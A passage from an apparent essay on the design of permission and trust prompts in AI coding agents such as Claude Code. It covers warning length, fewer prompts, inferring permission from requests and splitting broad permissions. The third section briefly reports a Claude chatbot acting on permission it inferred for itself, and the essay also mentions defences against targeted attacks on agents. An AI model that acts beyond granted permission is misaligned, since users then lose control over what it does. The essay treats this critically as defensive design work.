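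The rewritten trust prompt has 42 words above the answers, compared with 24 in the two sentences Utevsky quotes from version 2.1. The extra length is a serious objection to the rewrite, because developers often skim prompts and seem to become less careful as the number of prompts grows. If nobody reads the longer warning, it could be worse than a short one that people notice.

How long a prompt should be depends on how often it appears. Claude Code normally shows its trust prompt once per folder, and the decision may last for months, so a few more seconds of reading are reasonable. For a prompt that appears before every test run, one line about the effect, with the full command underneath, would be more practical.

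Vendors can also draw attention to important prompts by removing others. Wang and colleagues describe how designers improved people's responses to browser warnings about insecure connections by simplifying the language, showing fewer warnings and making the safe choice automatic. Wang and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes, so it's unclear how much the simpler language helped. They also report that RTBAS, a research system that asks only about risky actions, stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%.

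Yee suggests another way to reduce prompts, by inferring permission from what the user has already pointed to. If a developer types "fix the rounding error in `invoice.py`", asking separately for permission to edit that file adds little. The tool would still ask before starting an MCP server, because the request doesn't cover that.

Tools need strict limits on when they can infer permission from a request. The Claude chatbot also said it had done this when it created a draft under "Needs approval". A safer tool would use ordinary code to check that the developer had named the exact file and that the file wasn't a link to another location. It would also ask whenever its settings say it will, even if the request seemed to imply permission.

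If an accurate prompt is too long, the permission may be too broad. Trusting a folder in Claude Code can allow the agent to use the project's settings, start its MCP servers and run its hooks. Separating these permissions would shorten each prompt, and Claude Code could show the prompt for a server only when the agent first needed it.

Nobody has tested the two rewritten examples with developers, so they may need changes. The trust prompt doesn't depend entirely on careful reading, because a developer who presses Enter without looking at it opens the project with the MCP server off.
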